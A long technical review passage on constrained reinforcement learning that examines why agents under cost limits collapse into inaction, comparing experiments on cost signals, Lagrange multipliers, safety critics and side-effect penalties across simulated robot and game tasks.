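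On the ant task, returns fell when the limit rose from 25 to 400. The standard multiplier's return fell from 3,387 to 2,727, and the PID-controlled multiplier's fell from 3,332 to 2,204. Any policy that meets a limit of 25 also meets a limit of 400, so raising the limit cannot lower the best achievable return. Differences of this size on the ant task can therefore come from training alone.

A sweep can help set a cap that keeps the multiplier from becoming excessive. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, did this for agents that adapt to new tasks from their own recent experience, without further training. Their multiplier makes actions with a high predicted cost less likely. They tried fixed values from 0.3 to 1,000 on the training tasks and found that larger values lowered return and usually lowered the share of episodes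 that went over budget. They then set the cap at the largest value that kept average return above 75% of its level without a multiplier. This rule limits collapse directly, unlike the theoretical cap based on the margin. However, the cap doesn't depend on the cost limit, so the multiplier may stop rising before the agent meets that limit.

The constraint in the button task looks more genuinely restrictive. At a limit of 10, the standard multiplier earned a reward of 0.5 at a cost of 7.8, and the fixed multiplier earned 0.3 while slightly exceeding the limit. Only the PID-controlled multiplier earned much more (3.8), at a cost of 15.6.

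Even so, these agents could have earned a return above 0.5. The policy trained with the fixed multiplier for the limit of 25 earned a return of 3.8 at a cost of 14.1. An agent that used this policy in 35% of episodes and the 0.5-return policy in the rest would average a cost of 10 and a return of about 1.6. That return is still low, but it is three times the reported figure and requires no further learning.

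### The same tasks with another learner

A different learner did far better on the button task. Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained an agent that observes how much of its cost budget remains, with the budget varying between 0 and 30 from episode to episode. They could then test one trained agent at several budgets without retraining it. They did this on 22 tasks, including the same four navigation tasks (average cost again in parentheses):

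| Task | Budget 0 | Budget 5 | Budget 15 | Budget 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 50.8 (0.2) | 51.0 (2.3) | 51.2 (7.2) | 51.4 (14.6) |
| Goal | 20.6 (1.9) | 22.7 (2.4) | 24.4 (7.3) | 25.4 (12.0) |
| Button | 1.4 (2.4) | 6.3 (3.3) | 10.5 (8.2) | 13.4 (15.7) |
| Push | 13.5 (1.9) | 14.2 (2.7) | 15.1 (5.0) | 15.6 (10.4) |

At a cost of about 8, this agent earned a return of 10.5 on the button task, compared with 0.5 in the sweep by Spoor and colleagues. The results changed even more on the goal and push tasks, where returns in the earlier sweep collapsed when the limit fell from 25 to 10. This agent kept most of its return on both tasks at a limit of zero. The button task was the only one where return still dropped steeply as the limit tightened.

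The budgets in this table limit excess cost in each episode, not average cost, so the studies should be compared on measured costs. They also trained for different lengths of time and measured performance differently. But when Moghimi and Ávila Pires ran PPO with a standard multiplier on the button task, it scored 4.5 at a cost of 23.2, close to the earlier study's result, so a difference in the task is unlikely to explain the gap.

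The change of constraint does not explain the difference in return either. Moghimi and Ávila Pires also tested a simpler version of their agent that used an ordinary limit on expected cost and could not observe its remaining budget. On the button task with a limit of 5, it earned a return of 7.6 at a cost of 5.2. This policy also satisfies the earlier study's limit of 10, so that limit did not force the return of that study's agents down to 0.5. The simpler version kept two standard improvements, estimating the whole distribution of future reward and cost instead of only the average, and learning from several steps of experience at a time.

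Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that their curves may depend on the learning algorithm. In a preliminary test on the circle task, they replaced PPO with SAC, an algorithm that reuses old experience, and got a different curve with a worse trade-off. They also caution that a steep slope does not mean a task is hard to learn.

A flat curve can also be misleading. Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained an existing method called Sauté, which replaces the agent's reward with a large penalty once its budget is gone, at budgets of 5 and 25. On the push task with the simple robot, its return was 0.5 at the lower budget and 0.3 at the higher one. Both returns are close to zero, while another agent reached 13.5 on the same task with a budget of zero. Changing the limit had little effect because Sauté was failing at both budgets, so the near-zero slope doesn't have its usual meaning that the limit hardly matters.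 A sweep therefore needs at least one result showing that the learner can do the task.

### Limits at and near zero

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) reports that when the limit is close to zero, learners that use Lagrange multipliers often either break it or meet it without completing the task. The paper attributes this to inaccurate estimates of future reward and cost. Its own agent, which plans inside a learned model of its surroundings, achieved nearly zero cost on several Safety-Gymnasium tasks while still earning reward. This again suggests that the limit alone did not cause the failures.

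The multiplier also causes trouble when the limit is zero, because it can then never fall. The agent built by Moghimi and Ávila Pires has this problem at every budget, because it limits the excess cost, which is never negative. No policy is strictly feasible under such a constraint, so they subtract a small tolerance from the excess before each update, which lets an episode within budget lower the multiplier slightly.

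To measure the effect, they trained a simulated car on the goal task with three tolerances. The table gives return, with cost in parentheses, averaged over five seeds:

| Tolerance | Budget 0 | Budget 5 | Budget 15 | Budget 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.3 (0.8) | 26.8 (1.1) | 31.7 (4.7) | 32.8 (10.0) |
| 0.000001 | 26.2 (1.5) | 30.1 (2.2) | 32.2 (6.4) | 33.3 (11.0) |
| 0.0001 | 28.4 (1.8) | 31.2 (2.5) | 33.0 (7.1) | 33.9 (11.5) |

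The largest tolerance more than doubled the return at a budget of zero but made little difference at a budget of 25. Moghimi and Ávila Pires explain that with no tolerance the agent can never undo the multiplier's increases from early in training, which leaves it too cautious. The extra return at a budget of zero came with extra cost, and none of the three agents achieved zero cost, so a designer who meant zero literally would have to reject all of them.

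The explanation is also incomplete. With a tolerance of 0.000001, it takes a million clean episodes under the published update rule to undo the increase in the multiplier from one unit of excess cost. Training lasted only three million steps, far too few for the agent to complete that many episodes. Many optimisers enlarge very small updates, which may be why such a small tolerance still had an effect. The experiment is good evidence that the tolerance affects return, but weaker evidence of how it does so.

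The number of multipliers had an even larger effect. The agent keeps separate multipliers for different budgets between 0 and 30. At a budget of 5, it earned 30.1 with 31 multipliers. With only four, it collapsed, earning 0.1 at a cost of 0.5 and leaving nine-tenths of its budget unused. The agent with four multipliers had trained only at budgets of 0, 10, 20 and 30, so it had never trained at a budget of 5.

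The simpler version, with an ordinary expected-cost limit, shows how easily someone could blame a limit of zero for a failure in training. On the goal task with the simple robot, it earned 26.8 at a limit of 5 and −0.6 at a limit of zero. This drop doesn't prove that the task requires some cost, because the stricter limit also raised average cost from 4.2 to 8.2, making the agent both useless and less safe. The full method earned 20.6 on the same task at a cost of only 1.9. Mani and colleagues' simulated hand stopped moving under a very tight limit, but showing that the limit was too strict would require the same kind of comparison.

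On some tasks, a budget of zero barely lowers the return. On the ant task, the full method earned a return of 3,290 at a budget of zero, with a cost of 0.9. That return is close to the best that Spoor and colleagues found at a limit of 25, and they had recommended a limit of 5 on this task as an example of a restrictive one. The full method's return fell to 3,089 when its budget rose to 25. After viewing the learned behaviour, Moghimi and Ávila Pires reported that agents on the velocity tasks tended to use their budget early by running too fast, then slow down. They suspect the change of pace makes the robots less stable.

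On the button tasks, by contrast, even the full method earned almost nothing at a budget of zero, with returns from −0.6 to 1.4 and costs from 2.4 to 3.4 across the four versions. No agent combined zero cost with a good return on these tasks, so the experiments produced no witness policy. The task may be impossible without some cost, or the learner may have missed a safe way to do it. A finer sweep with the same learner would not show which explanation is correct.

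### Loosening one constraint at a time

When an agent faces several constraints, loosening them separately can help locate the one responsible for a low return. The standard tasks add all kinds of cost together, but Moghimi and Ávila Pires also trained an agent with a separate limit and multiplier for each kind. On a harder version of the goal task, a car incurred one cost for entering hazard zones, another for touching vases and a third for setting vases in motion:

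| Hazard limit | Vase-contact limit | Vase-velocity limit | Return | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | 4.3 |
| 25 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 | 7.4 |
| 0 | 25 | 0 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 25 | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| 25 | 0 | 25 | 13.3 | 19.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.2 | 2.8 |
| 25 | 25 | 25 | 16.4 | 27.9 |

Loosening the vase-velocity limit alone raised return by 6.9 points, compared with 2.7 for the hazard limit. Loosening both raised it by 13.6 points, much more than the sum of the separate gains, so a designer who loosened one limit at a time would underestimate how much the two limits together reduce return. Perhaps routes that avoid hazards often run into vases, and vice versa.

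On a harder version of the push task, however, where the car incurred costs for hazards and pillars, the two constraints were nearly independent. Loosening the hazard limit from 0 to 25 added 2.8 points, loosening the pillar limit added 1.7, and loosening both added 4.6.

Loosening the vase-contact limit raised return by 2.5 points, although the agent hardly used the new allowance and its vase-contact cost rose only from 0.34 to 0.38. The gain probably came from the limit's effect on training. With a limit of zero, the multiplier for vase contact would have had almost no way to fall once it had risen. A higher limit removes that upward pressure even if the agent touches no more vases than before.

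The agent with all three limits at 5 gives further evidence of a training problem at zero. It earned more than the agent with all three limits at zero (5.2 versus 0) and had a lower average cost of every kind. The differences in cost were small relative to the variation between seeds, but the strict limits gave no visible safety benefit to offset the lost performance.

These results suggest that a designer should check the vase-velocity rule first. Loosening it alone raised its average cost from 1.7 to 5.2. The rule is misspecified if the designer added it only to discourage reckless driving and would not mind a vase sliding across the floor, but it may be right if the vases are fragile and valuable.

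## Experiments that vary the cost signal

An engineer can change the cost signal an agent receives while keeping the safety rule and its limit fixed. If a collapsed agent then does its task while its true cost stays within the limit, the rule did not cause the collapse.

### One rule, four signals

For a robot that has to reach a goal without entering a hazard zone, the simplest signal is a cost of 1 for each step inside the zone and 0 everywhere else. This matches the rule exactly, but the cost stays at 0 right up to the edge, so the robot gets no warning. After a few high-cost trips, it may avoid the whole area around the zone, including a safe route through that area.

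A dense cost penalizes the robot for being near the zone or moving towards it, as well as for entering it, so the robot learns something from every step. But if the only route to the goal passes close to the zone, every useful trip has a positive cost. With a cost limit of zero, the only permitted policy is to keep away, even though the safety rule itself allows the trip.

A learned cost estimate comes from a model trained on past failures or human labels. The agent treats the model's errors as real costs. An estimate that is 0.1 too high at every step adds 10 to the total cost of a 100-step run but only 1 to that of a 10-step run, which biases the agent towards ending runs early.

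The last option is to end the episode with a penalty when the robot enters the zone. Its effect depends on the other rewards. Suppose that on the island used by Mani and colleagues the goal is worth 50 and takes 10 steps to reach, water costs 60 and is two steps away, and either one ends the run. The cutoff is at 100 steps. A small reward or penalty on every step then changes the totals as follows:

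| Reward per step | Reach the goal | Shuttle until the cutoff | Enter the water |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 | −60 |
| +1 | 60 | 100 | −58 |
| −1 | 40 | −100 | −62 |

With the bonus, shuttling is the best policy, and changing the water penalty would not alter that. With the per-step penalty, reaching the goal is again the best policy, but an agent that has not found the goal does better by walking into the water than by staying alive. An engineer who adds a per-step penalty to stop an agent from stalling may therefore teach it to walk into the water. In this example, the bonus does harm above about 0.56 per step and the penalty above about 0.61.

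### Searching for a better cost function

*AutoCost* began with agents that kept entering hazards even with a cost limit of zero, the opposite of collapse. It used two learners in Safety Gym: CPO, the method from Achiam and colleagues that checks predicted cost at every policy update, and PPO with an adjusted Lagrange multiplier. Lowering the limit to −1 ended CPO's violations but greatly reduced its return, and it made little difference to PPO.

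The researchers then tried costs based on the change in distance to the nearest hazard. The first penalized the robot for the distance by which it approached and gave no credit for retreating. CPO soon stopped violating the constraint but earned much less reward. PPO came close to zero violations with a satisfactory return under the same cost signal, so the signal alone cannot explain CPO's low return.

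A flat cost of 1 for any step towards a hazard nearly eliminated violations for both learners, but their returns dropped badly. As written, the formula also assigns a cost of 1 when the distance stays the same, so a robot would incur the cost on every step unless it kept moving away. A third version assigned a negative cost for moving away, and neither learner reached zero violations. The negative costs cancel the positive ones, so without discounting the total is the starting distance minus the final distance. A robot could drive through a hazard and still have a total cost of zero if it finished as far away as it began.

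*AutoCost* replaced this guesswork with an evolutionary search. Each candidate was a neural network with 41 parameters that took the hazard sensor readings as input and produced an extra cost, which was added to the ordinary one. The search started with 50 random candidates and trained both learners under each, on a goal task with the simple robot and hazard zones. It kept the 10% of candidates with the fewest true violations and produced the next generation by adding random noise to their parameters or rescaling them. Return affected the selection only when more than 10% of the candidates had reached zero violations.

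No candidate in the first generation reached zero violations. With the final winner, both learners reached zero violations on the training task and on three other combinations of task and obstacle. Both also earned lower returns than with the ordinary cost alone. The paper calls performance comparable overall, but it plots the returns as curves and does not give a figure for the drop.

The winning evolved cost function puts a margin of extra cost around each hazard. The researchers compared it with hand-tuned margins, and one of these, three times the original size, also brought violations to zero but gave a much lower return. Both agents had the same learner and the same limit, and neither entered a hazard, so safety did not require the lower return. The evolved cost produced a witness policy, which shows that the wide margin discouraged useful conduct that the rule allowed.

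On a four-legged robot, adding an extra cost gave a better signal but did not help CPO, which could not do the task and earned no meaningful reward with or without it. PPO with the extra cost reached zero violations.

Neither learner ever reduced the combined cost to its limit of zero, even on the training task. Under the standard update, PPO's multiplier would therefore have kept rising, and longer training might have made a successful agent stop acting.

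### Costs learned from labelled runs

A designer who cannot write down a cost may still be able to judge whether a run was safe. In *TRACES*, Low and Kumar (2025) train a model on such judgments. Each label covers a whole run or part of one, and the model is not given the true cost or the limit. It assigns every step a factor between 0 and 1, and the product of the factors is the estimated probability that the run is safe. A factor of 1 means the step added no danger. The logarithms of the factors add up along a run, so an ordinary constrained learner can use them as costs.

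The intended constraint is that at least 90% of runs should be safe. The method instead requires the average logarithm of each run's estimated probability of being safe to be at least ln 0.9, or about −0.11. This is easier to compute but stricter. Suppose the model gives 95% of an agent's runs a probability of 1 and the other 5% a probability of 0.01. The average probability is about 0.95, which satisfies the intended constraint. But the average logarithm is 0.05 × ln 0.01, or about −0.23, so the learned constraint would reject this agent even if every estimate were correct.

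The experiments covered twelve simulated tasks with a true cost limit of 25 and eight training seeds. Low and Kumar compared their method, TraCeS, with PPO trained on the true cost and with RLSF, an earlier method that learns a yes-or-no cost but knows the limit. The table gives return on five of the tasks, with true cost in parentheses:

| Task | True cost known | RLSF | TraCeS |
|---|---|---|---|
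| Ant | 3,313 (14.4) | 2,221 (5.8) | 2,885 (19.5) |
| Half-cheetah | 3,008 (2.1) | 2,469 (0.5) | 2,373 (22.4) |
| Walker | 2,682 (10.3) | 2,798 (0.3) | 2,211 (24.1) |
| Hopper | 1,046 (29.1) | 1,578 (20.4) | 1,611 (17.1) |
| Circle (simple robot) | 46.6 (21.5) | 41.9 (1.6) | 43.2 (16.2) |

None of these agents collapsed, and TraCeS stayed within the limit on all twelve tasks. The clearest sign of a learned cost that forbids too much is RLSF's result on the ant, where its cost was less than a quarter of the limit and its return was a third lower than that of the agent given the true cost. Low cost alone does not establish the problem, because on the walker RLSF incurred almost no cost and had the highest return of the three.

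On the half-cheetah, TraCeS used most of the cost limit but earned less reward than the agent given the true cost, which used hardly any of it. An engineer who checked only whether the limit went unused would miss this problem, as with the wrongly recorded detour cost earlier. One possible reason is that TraCeS assigns cost to different steps than the true cost does. Its inferred cost usually peaks when the accumulated true cost reaches 25, because that is when the label changes from safe to unsafe.

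Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2023), in *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad*, do not use step-by-step costs. They argue that turning a limit on whole runs into local constraints can overestimate or underestimate the cost at each state, which makes policies too cautious or too aggressive. Their agent imitates runs that earned enough reward within the limit and avoids runs that broke the limit or earned too little.

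They also prove that learning only from bad runs, defined for the proof as costly runs with low reward, is not guaranteed to improve return. With no good runs to imitate, every policy that never produces a bad run counts as equally good. If the labels mark only danger, an agent that stands still and incurs no cost is therefore rated as highly as one that does its job safely. TraCeS also uses such labels, but it still maximises the task reward.

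### Violations the agent cannot avoid

A car already sliding towards a wall may hit it whatever the agent does. If the cost signal includes every such collision, the multiplier can keep rising even though the agent has done nothing wrong. In *Do No Harm*, Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024) propose that the cost include only harm beyond what a default safe policy would have caused. In their experiments, the default policy braked as hard as possible, with some steering in one of the two tasks.

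Subtracting the recorded cost of staying put fixes the earlier example, in which the robot's starting spot added 2 units to every policy's cost. Without those 2 units, the detour again meets its limit of 1.

A simple version of the idea requires the agent to do no worse than the default on average, which lets unusually safe behaviour in one situation offset a needless crash in another. The full version makes the comparison at every state the agent visits. It simulates what the default policy would have done under the same random events the agent encountered, such as a patch of low friction. The agent is penalised only if its own violation was worse, and it gets no credit for being safer than the default.

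Vaskov and colleagues tested this on a rover in a U-shaped corridor and on a truck parking a trailer. They started 20,000 test vehicles in random states and measured success after excluding the starts from which the default policy would have violated the constraint, which were half of the rover's and 22% of the truck's. With the best harm constraint, the rover succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 89% to 97% for the methods that did not use harm. The truck succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 79% to 92%. Simulating the default policy lengthened training by 5% for the rover and 25% for the truck.

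The results support the new signal, but they do not show that it can undo a collapse, because none of the other agents had collapsed. The experiments also left out the case that motivated the work, an agent penalized in full for violations it could not avoid. Agents trained under the ordinary constraint started only from states chosen to be safe, and those that also started from states where violations were unavoidable had a relaxed constraint.

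### Penalties on side effects

Some designers penalise unnecessary changes to the world instead of listing forbidden events. Low and Kumar mention two families of methods. One preserves the agent's ability to reach other states and includes relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018. The other is attainable utility preservation, from Turner and colleagues in 2020, which preserves the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Both need a baseline, which is the state of affairs that counts as normal when the penalty is calculated.

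If the baseline is the starting state, the penalty includes changes the agent did not cause, so the agent can gain by preventing them. For example, it might take away someone's lunch to stop them eating it. The *inaction baseline* instead compares the world with how it would have turned out if the agent had done nothing. This removes the reason to interfere, but doing nothing then always has a penalty of zero. Suppose delivering a parcel is worth 10 and changes the world by 4 units, because the parcel moves and a door is left open. Nobody minds the open door, but if the penalty is 3 per unit, the delivery scores −2 and the agent does nothing.

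The inaction baseline can also encourage the agent to undo its work. If the agent keeps its reward after the delivery, taking the parcel back reduces the penalty by bringing the world closer to how it would be had the agent done nothing. The *stepwise inaction baseline* avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing from the current state, so earlier changes no longer affect the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues compared the baselines in small grid worlds built to expose these incentives. Simpler baselines led to interference or undoing, while the stepwise baseline combined with relative reachability avoided both.

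Doing nothing still has no penalty under the stepwise baseline, so a large enough penalty weight makes it optimal. Relative reachability reduces the problem by penalising the agent only for options it destroys. Attainable utility preservation penalises gains in ability as well as losses, so picking up a useful tool can incur a penalty. The engineer can also lower the weight or exempt changes that the task requires.

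Vaskov and colleagues' constraint also assigns zero cost to its default policy, braking. But it assigns zero cost to moving without a violation too, so braking has no advantage over driving safely.

### A critic that blocks its own correction

A *safety critic* is a learned model that predicts how likely an action is to lead to failure. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, the policy proposes an action and the agent takes it only if the critic's estimate is below a threshold. Otherwise the policy proposes another, up to 100 times. If none passes, the agent takes the action with the lowest estimate. The outcome goes into the critic's training data. Training deliberately makes the critic overestimate risk by raising its estimates for actions the policy currently favours and lowering them for actions already in the data.

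Suppose the threshold is 5% and crossing a certain bridge leads to failure 1% of the time, but the critic estimates the risk at 10%. The agent never crosses, so no crossing enters the data and the estimate stays at 10%. If the true risk were 10% and the estimate 1%, the agent would cross, sometimes fall, and learn from the falls. Experience therefore corrects estimates that are too low but can leave those that are too high unchanged, unless the critic learns enough from similar actions elsewhere.

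The threshold can be extremely strict. It equals (1 − γ) times the allowed failure rate minus the rate in the previous round of training, with the subtraction done first. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, an allowed rate of 3% and a previous rate of 1%, the threshold is 0.01 × 0.02, or one in 5,000. If the previous rate was above 3%, the threshold is negative and no action can pass. The agent then takes whichever action looks least risky, which for many robots could be standing still.

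The evidence so far shows slower or weaker learning rather than complete collapse. The original experiments did not report such a freeze, though reward rose more slowly under stricter limits. The method reduced catastrophic failures by up to half compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, with similar or better task reward. Mani and colleagues later tested it on the goal and button tasks, where it kept to the constraint better than another method that reuses old experience but did worse at the task.

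Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues (2023) use the same asymmetry in *C-MCTS* to argue that their method eventually becomes safe. Their agent plans by searching a tree of possible futures, and a critic removes branches whose estimated cost is too high. If the critic underestimates a branch's cost, the agent follows the branch in a simulator, incurs the cost and corrects the critic. An overestimate removes the branch from the search, so the agent does not try it. They acknowledge that the result may be safe but overly conservative.

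In practice, Parthasarathy and colleagues' agent did not become overly cautious. It earned more than an earlier planning method on a task where a rover collects rocks, and ran closer to the cost limit. Two design choices probably helped. They trained the critic on simulated runs with many different multipliers, which included unsafe behaviour. They also trained several critics at once and ignored warnings when the critics disagreed too much. With a tight limit on disagreement, the agent ignored most warnings and exceeded its cost limit, but with a looser one it acted on more of them and stayed within its cost limit.

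A critic can lack the data it needs even when nobody deliberately makes it pessimistic. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes safety-filter critics that learn only from a safety policy's own actions. If that policy never grasps a bag, the critic has little data for judging whether grasping is safe, which the filter must decide when the robot is in use.

Changing the threshold does not remove the trade-off between safety and exploration. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025), looser thresholds let an agent cover more of its environment but made exploration catastrophically unsafe. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) varied the amount of pessimism during learning and also describes the trade-off between pessimism and exploration as inherent.

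However, a better critic can improve the trade-off. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary bellman operator* (2024) compared two critics on keeping a pendulum from falling. A standard critic was completely safe only at its strictest thresholds, which left the agent few actions to try. A critic trained with a different update rule was almost perfectly safe and still allowed varied behaviour.

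### Undoing a collapse

A small maze experiment in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to fixing degenerate conservatism. A short path to the goal usually costs 2, but costs 20 if a guard is present. A longer path always costs 4. The constraint caps the average cost of the worst 5% of runs at 5, so the short path violates it and the long path is a witness policy, but a standard risk-averse agent sometimes took neither path.

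The reward does not explain this. Each of the first 32 steps costs a point and the goal is worth 16, so never reaching the goal scores −32, while reaching it by any route scores at least −16. (This leaves out a one-point bonus that the researchers placed in a corner to encourage the agent to explore the long path.)

McCarthy and colleagues suspected that the agent had overestimated the cost of the long path and so had not explored it enough. They kept the limit and the true costs, but made the agent explore using optimistic estimates, with lower costs and higher rewards where its critics disagreed. They trained ten agents with this change and ten without it at two guard probabilities. Optimistic exploration raised the share that learned the long path from 60% to 100% when the guard was present 15% of the time, and from 30% to 80% when it was present 10% of the time.

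This is good evidence that the constraint did not cause the problem, but it does not isolate the cost estimate as the cause, because the optimism applied to reward as well. The figures also do not separate agents that took neither path from those that took the forbidden one. The remedy is risky because the method is designed to produce a safe final policy and does not guarantee safety during exploration.

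Better initial information can reduce that risk. The agent in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) starts with a belief about how dangerous each action is and rejects any action whose expected risk is above a limit. When the initial belief was too pessimistic, the agent never tried some actions that may have been optimal. With a highly accurate initial belief and a risk limit of 0.33%, it almost never entered an unsafe state and approached the best return faster than in any other setup.

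## Experiments that hold the constraint fixed and change the learner

Suppose two agents have the same task, cost signal and cost limit, and one collapses while the other does the task within the limit. The second agent's policy is a witness policy, so the first agent's failure must come from how it learned. Some researchers have run such comparisons to explain collapse, but many more have run them to show that a new algorithm beats older ones.

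### An agent that knows how far away the water is

Mani and colleagues trained two versions of their island agent with the same reward, the same penalty and the same four islands. One saw only an image of the grid and ended up shuttling near its start. The other also saw the number of steps from its cell to the nearest water, and it learned to reach the goal.

In principle the number adds no information, because the cells can be counted from the grid. It only saves the agent from learning to count them. So walking to the goal was still worthwhile despite the penalty for water, and the image-only agent failed to discover this.

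Both agents learn by estimating how much future reward each action will bring. The agent given its distance from the water learned low values for cells beside the water and high values for cells three steps away, while the agent without that information learned low values for every cell.

Mani and colleagues attribute this to *primacy bias*, the lasting influence of early experience on later learning, which Nikishin and colleagues described in 2022. Early in training, the agent often falls into the water, and the penalties shape its estimates before it has had much success. The resulting cautious policy then keeps it from gathering better evidence.

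The experiment supports the second half of this account better than the first, because it did not vary when the penalties came. An agent that cannot tell shore from interior in an image might undervalue every cell even if its penalties were spread evenly over training.

If early experience is to blame, erasing it should help, and Nikishin and colleagues had proposed resetting the agent to do this. When Mani and colleagues tried resets, the agent failed far more often during training and its performance did not improve significantly. A reset agent has to relearn that water is dangerous, and the penalties it receives while doing so may bias it again. The result neither refutes nor supports the explanation.

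### The hand that stopped moving

The simulated hand has 24 degrees of freedom and must turn a pen to a random target position. Mani and colleagues trained it with CPO, the method from Achiam and colleagues, under a series of cost limits. As the limit fell, the hand dropped the pen less often but also completed less of the task. At a limit of 0.01, it did not move. They again attribute this to early penalties.

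The limit itself could also be the cause. The hand cannot pick the pen up again, so it can drop it at most once per episode, and a limit of 0.01 allows roughly one drop in a hundred episodes. Perhaps no policy can turn the pen that reliably. Mani and colleagues ran their main comparisons at a limit of 0.1 because agents with a limit of zero learned nothing about the task.

They also compared plain CPO with their own improved version at several levels of strictness. The improved version had the better trade-off, and its advantage grew as safety became more important. This suggests that the problem lies in the learner. But the comparison counts drops throughout training, so it cannot show whether a finished policy drops the pen less than 1% of the time.

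The unused-limit argument gives a partial answer. A motionless hand that never drops the pen uses none of its limit. Suppose a competent policy drops the pen in 10% of episodes. The hand could use that policy in one episode out of ten and keep still in the others, for an expected cost of exactly 0.01 and a higher return. So keeping still is not the best policy under this limit, even if no competent policy can meet the limit alone. But the best policy might still be motionless in nine episodes out of ten, and a network that chooses each action separately may be unable to represent such a mixture.

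A limit this low is also hard to learn from. If a hand has a 1% chance of dropping the pen in each episode, it will drop it twice or more in about a quarter of 100-episode batches. The learner would then measure a cost of at least twice the limit and become more cautious, even though the policy was acceptable.

The 0.01 case is therefore weaker evidence than the island case. The learner probably missed a better policy, but nobody has shown that the hand can do its task within the limit.

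### Giving the learner an estimate of danger

Real tasks rarely provide the distance to danger, so Mani and colleagues built a method that learns to estimate it. After each episode, the method labels every state with the number of steps that remained before an unsafe event. If there was none, every state gets the maximum, which was 40 steps for the hand and 80 for the goal and button tasks. A neural network learns to predict these labels as probabilities, and the agent receives the prediction as an extra input. The reward, the cost and the limit stay the same.

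They added this estimate to several existing learners. The table shows two of them, CPO and CRPO. CRPO switches between raising reward and reducing cost. The figures are averages over five seeds. In the driving task, each collision costs 1 and the limit is 1.

| Learner | Pen: return | Pen: drops in training | Driving: success | Goal: return | Button: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 4,154 | 6,667 | 9% | 6.3 | 0.9 |
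| CPO with estimate | 7,176 | 4,797 | 47% | 11.6 | 2.2 |
| CRPO | 7,893 | 5,752 | 22% | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| CRPO with estimate | 8,800 | 4,626 | 53% | 10.5 | 3.1 |

Plain CPO failed in nine drives out of ten. With the estimate, the same algorithm succeeded in almost half of its drives and had fewer collisions during training, although its success rate varied a lot between seeds, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points. An engineer who had seen only the plain CPO results might have concluded that the collision limit was too strict.

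The goal and button results need more care because the cost limit on those tasks was 10 per thousand-step episode. Averaged over training, CPO's cost on the goal task was about 16 per episode, and the estimate lowered it only to about 15. These averages include early exploration, so they don't show whether the finished policies met the limit. Moghimi and Ávila Pires provide better evidence that the goal task allows a good return under the constraint, because their agent did well at a much lower cost on a newer version of the task.

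Changing the robot's sensors had a similarly large effect. On the goal task, plain CPO's return was 6.5 with a laser rangefinder, 3.8 with a depth camera and 2.5 with a colour camera, and its cost rose as its return fell. With the estimate added, the returns were 11.6, 9.4 and 8.1. The robot with the rangefinder had the same limit as the camera robot, whose low return could be mistaken for the effect of a strict limit.

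The quantity being estimated also matters. When Mani and colleagues instead supplied the probability of failure under the agent's current policy, CPO did not improve. They explain that CPO already learns this quantity to enforce its limit. Predicting the steps to danger from the current policy's experience alone helped, but adding experience from earlier policies helped more. This fits the idea that a cautious agent does worse because it sees too little of its surroundings.

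The method fails in its own way when a long one-way track ends in disaster. At the start of the track, the disaster is many steps away, so the estimate rates the position as safe even though the agent can no longer avoid it.

### Five constraints and a demand for success

Roy, Girgis and colleagues gave a cleaner demonstration in an older study, *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained characters for video games. In their small arena, a character had to reach a green tile while obeying rules about how often it did certain things. For example, it had to look at a marker at least 90% of the time and could spend at most 1% of its time in lava and at most 1% with its energy too low.

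The first experiments used fixed penalties, with seven possible weights per rule, ranging from a tenth of the main reward's scale to ten times it. With the marker rule alone, all seven agents obeyed it and many also did the task well. With the lava rule added, only 2 of the 49 weight combinations produced an agent that obeyed both rules and performed well. With all three rules, none of the 343 combinations did.

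They then replaced the fixed penalties with adjusted Lagrange multipliers and added two more rules, a speed limit and a cap on time spent off the ground. The agent could learn the task under any one of the five rules alone. Under all five together, it obeyed the rules but failed at the task entirely. It had settled into trivial behaviour that it could hardly leave without breaking a rule.

A sixth constraint fixed the problem by requiring the agent to reach the goal in at least 99% of episodes. With it, the agent obeyed the original five constraints and completed the task.

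Any policy that satisfies all six constraints also satisfies the first five, so the successful agent shows that the five rules had never ruled out the task. It is also a witness policy for the three-rule problem, since those three rules are among the five. The rules therefore cannot be the reason all 343 penalty settings failed. Some of those settings might have worked with more training, however, because Roy and colleagues trained the penalty agents for 3 million steps and the five-rule agents for 10 million.

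The way the method divides its attention explains why the extra constraint helps. To stop multipliers from growing too large, Roy and colleagues convert them into shares that add up to 1, and the main reward gets whatever share is left:

$$\lambda_0 = \frac{e^{a_0}}{e^{a_0} + \sum_{k} e^{z_k}}.$$

Here a₀ is a fixed number for the reward, and each zₖ rises while the agent breaks rule k. If one zₖ is 3 above a₀, the reward gets about 5% of the weight. If five are, it gets about 1%, and the agent has almost no reason to learn the task until it satisfies the rules. By then it may have learned to satisfy them by doing nothing.

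A success constraint has its own multiplier, which grows while the agent fails to reach the goal. In the best-performing version, the learner also applies this weight to the main reward. In the example with five broken rules, a success constraint with the same multiplier as the others would raise the reward's weight from under 1% to about 17%. The main reward includes small bonuses for getting closer to the goal, so it guides the agent even before the agent first reaches the goal.

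Roy and colleagues say the remedy encourages the agent to pass through policies that break the rules on the way to better ones, which is harmless in a game but may not be with a physical robot. The designer must also know what success rate is achievable. If the agent cannot reach 99%, the success constraint will keep conflicting with the safety rules. In a much larger game world, the researchers required only 80%, and the agent did the task under four rules after up to 50 million steps.

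They also tested a constraint that really was impossible, a ban on ever touching the ground. They kept the ban in place for 7.5 million steps, then replaced it with a rule the agent could obey. With ordinary multipliers, the weight on the ban kept growing until the agent's value estimates diverged and its performance collapsed. With the shares, training stayed stable, so the collapse was avoidable even though the constraint was impossible to satisfy.

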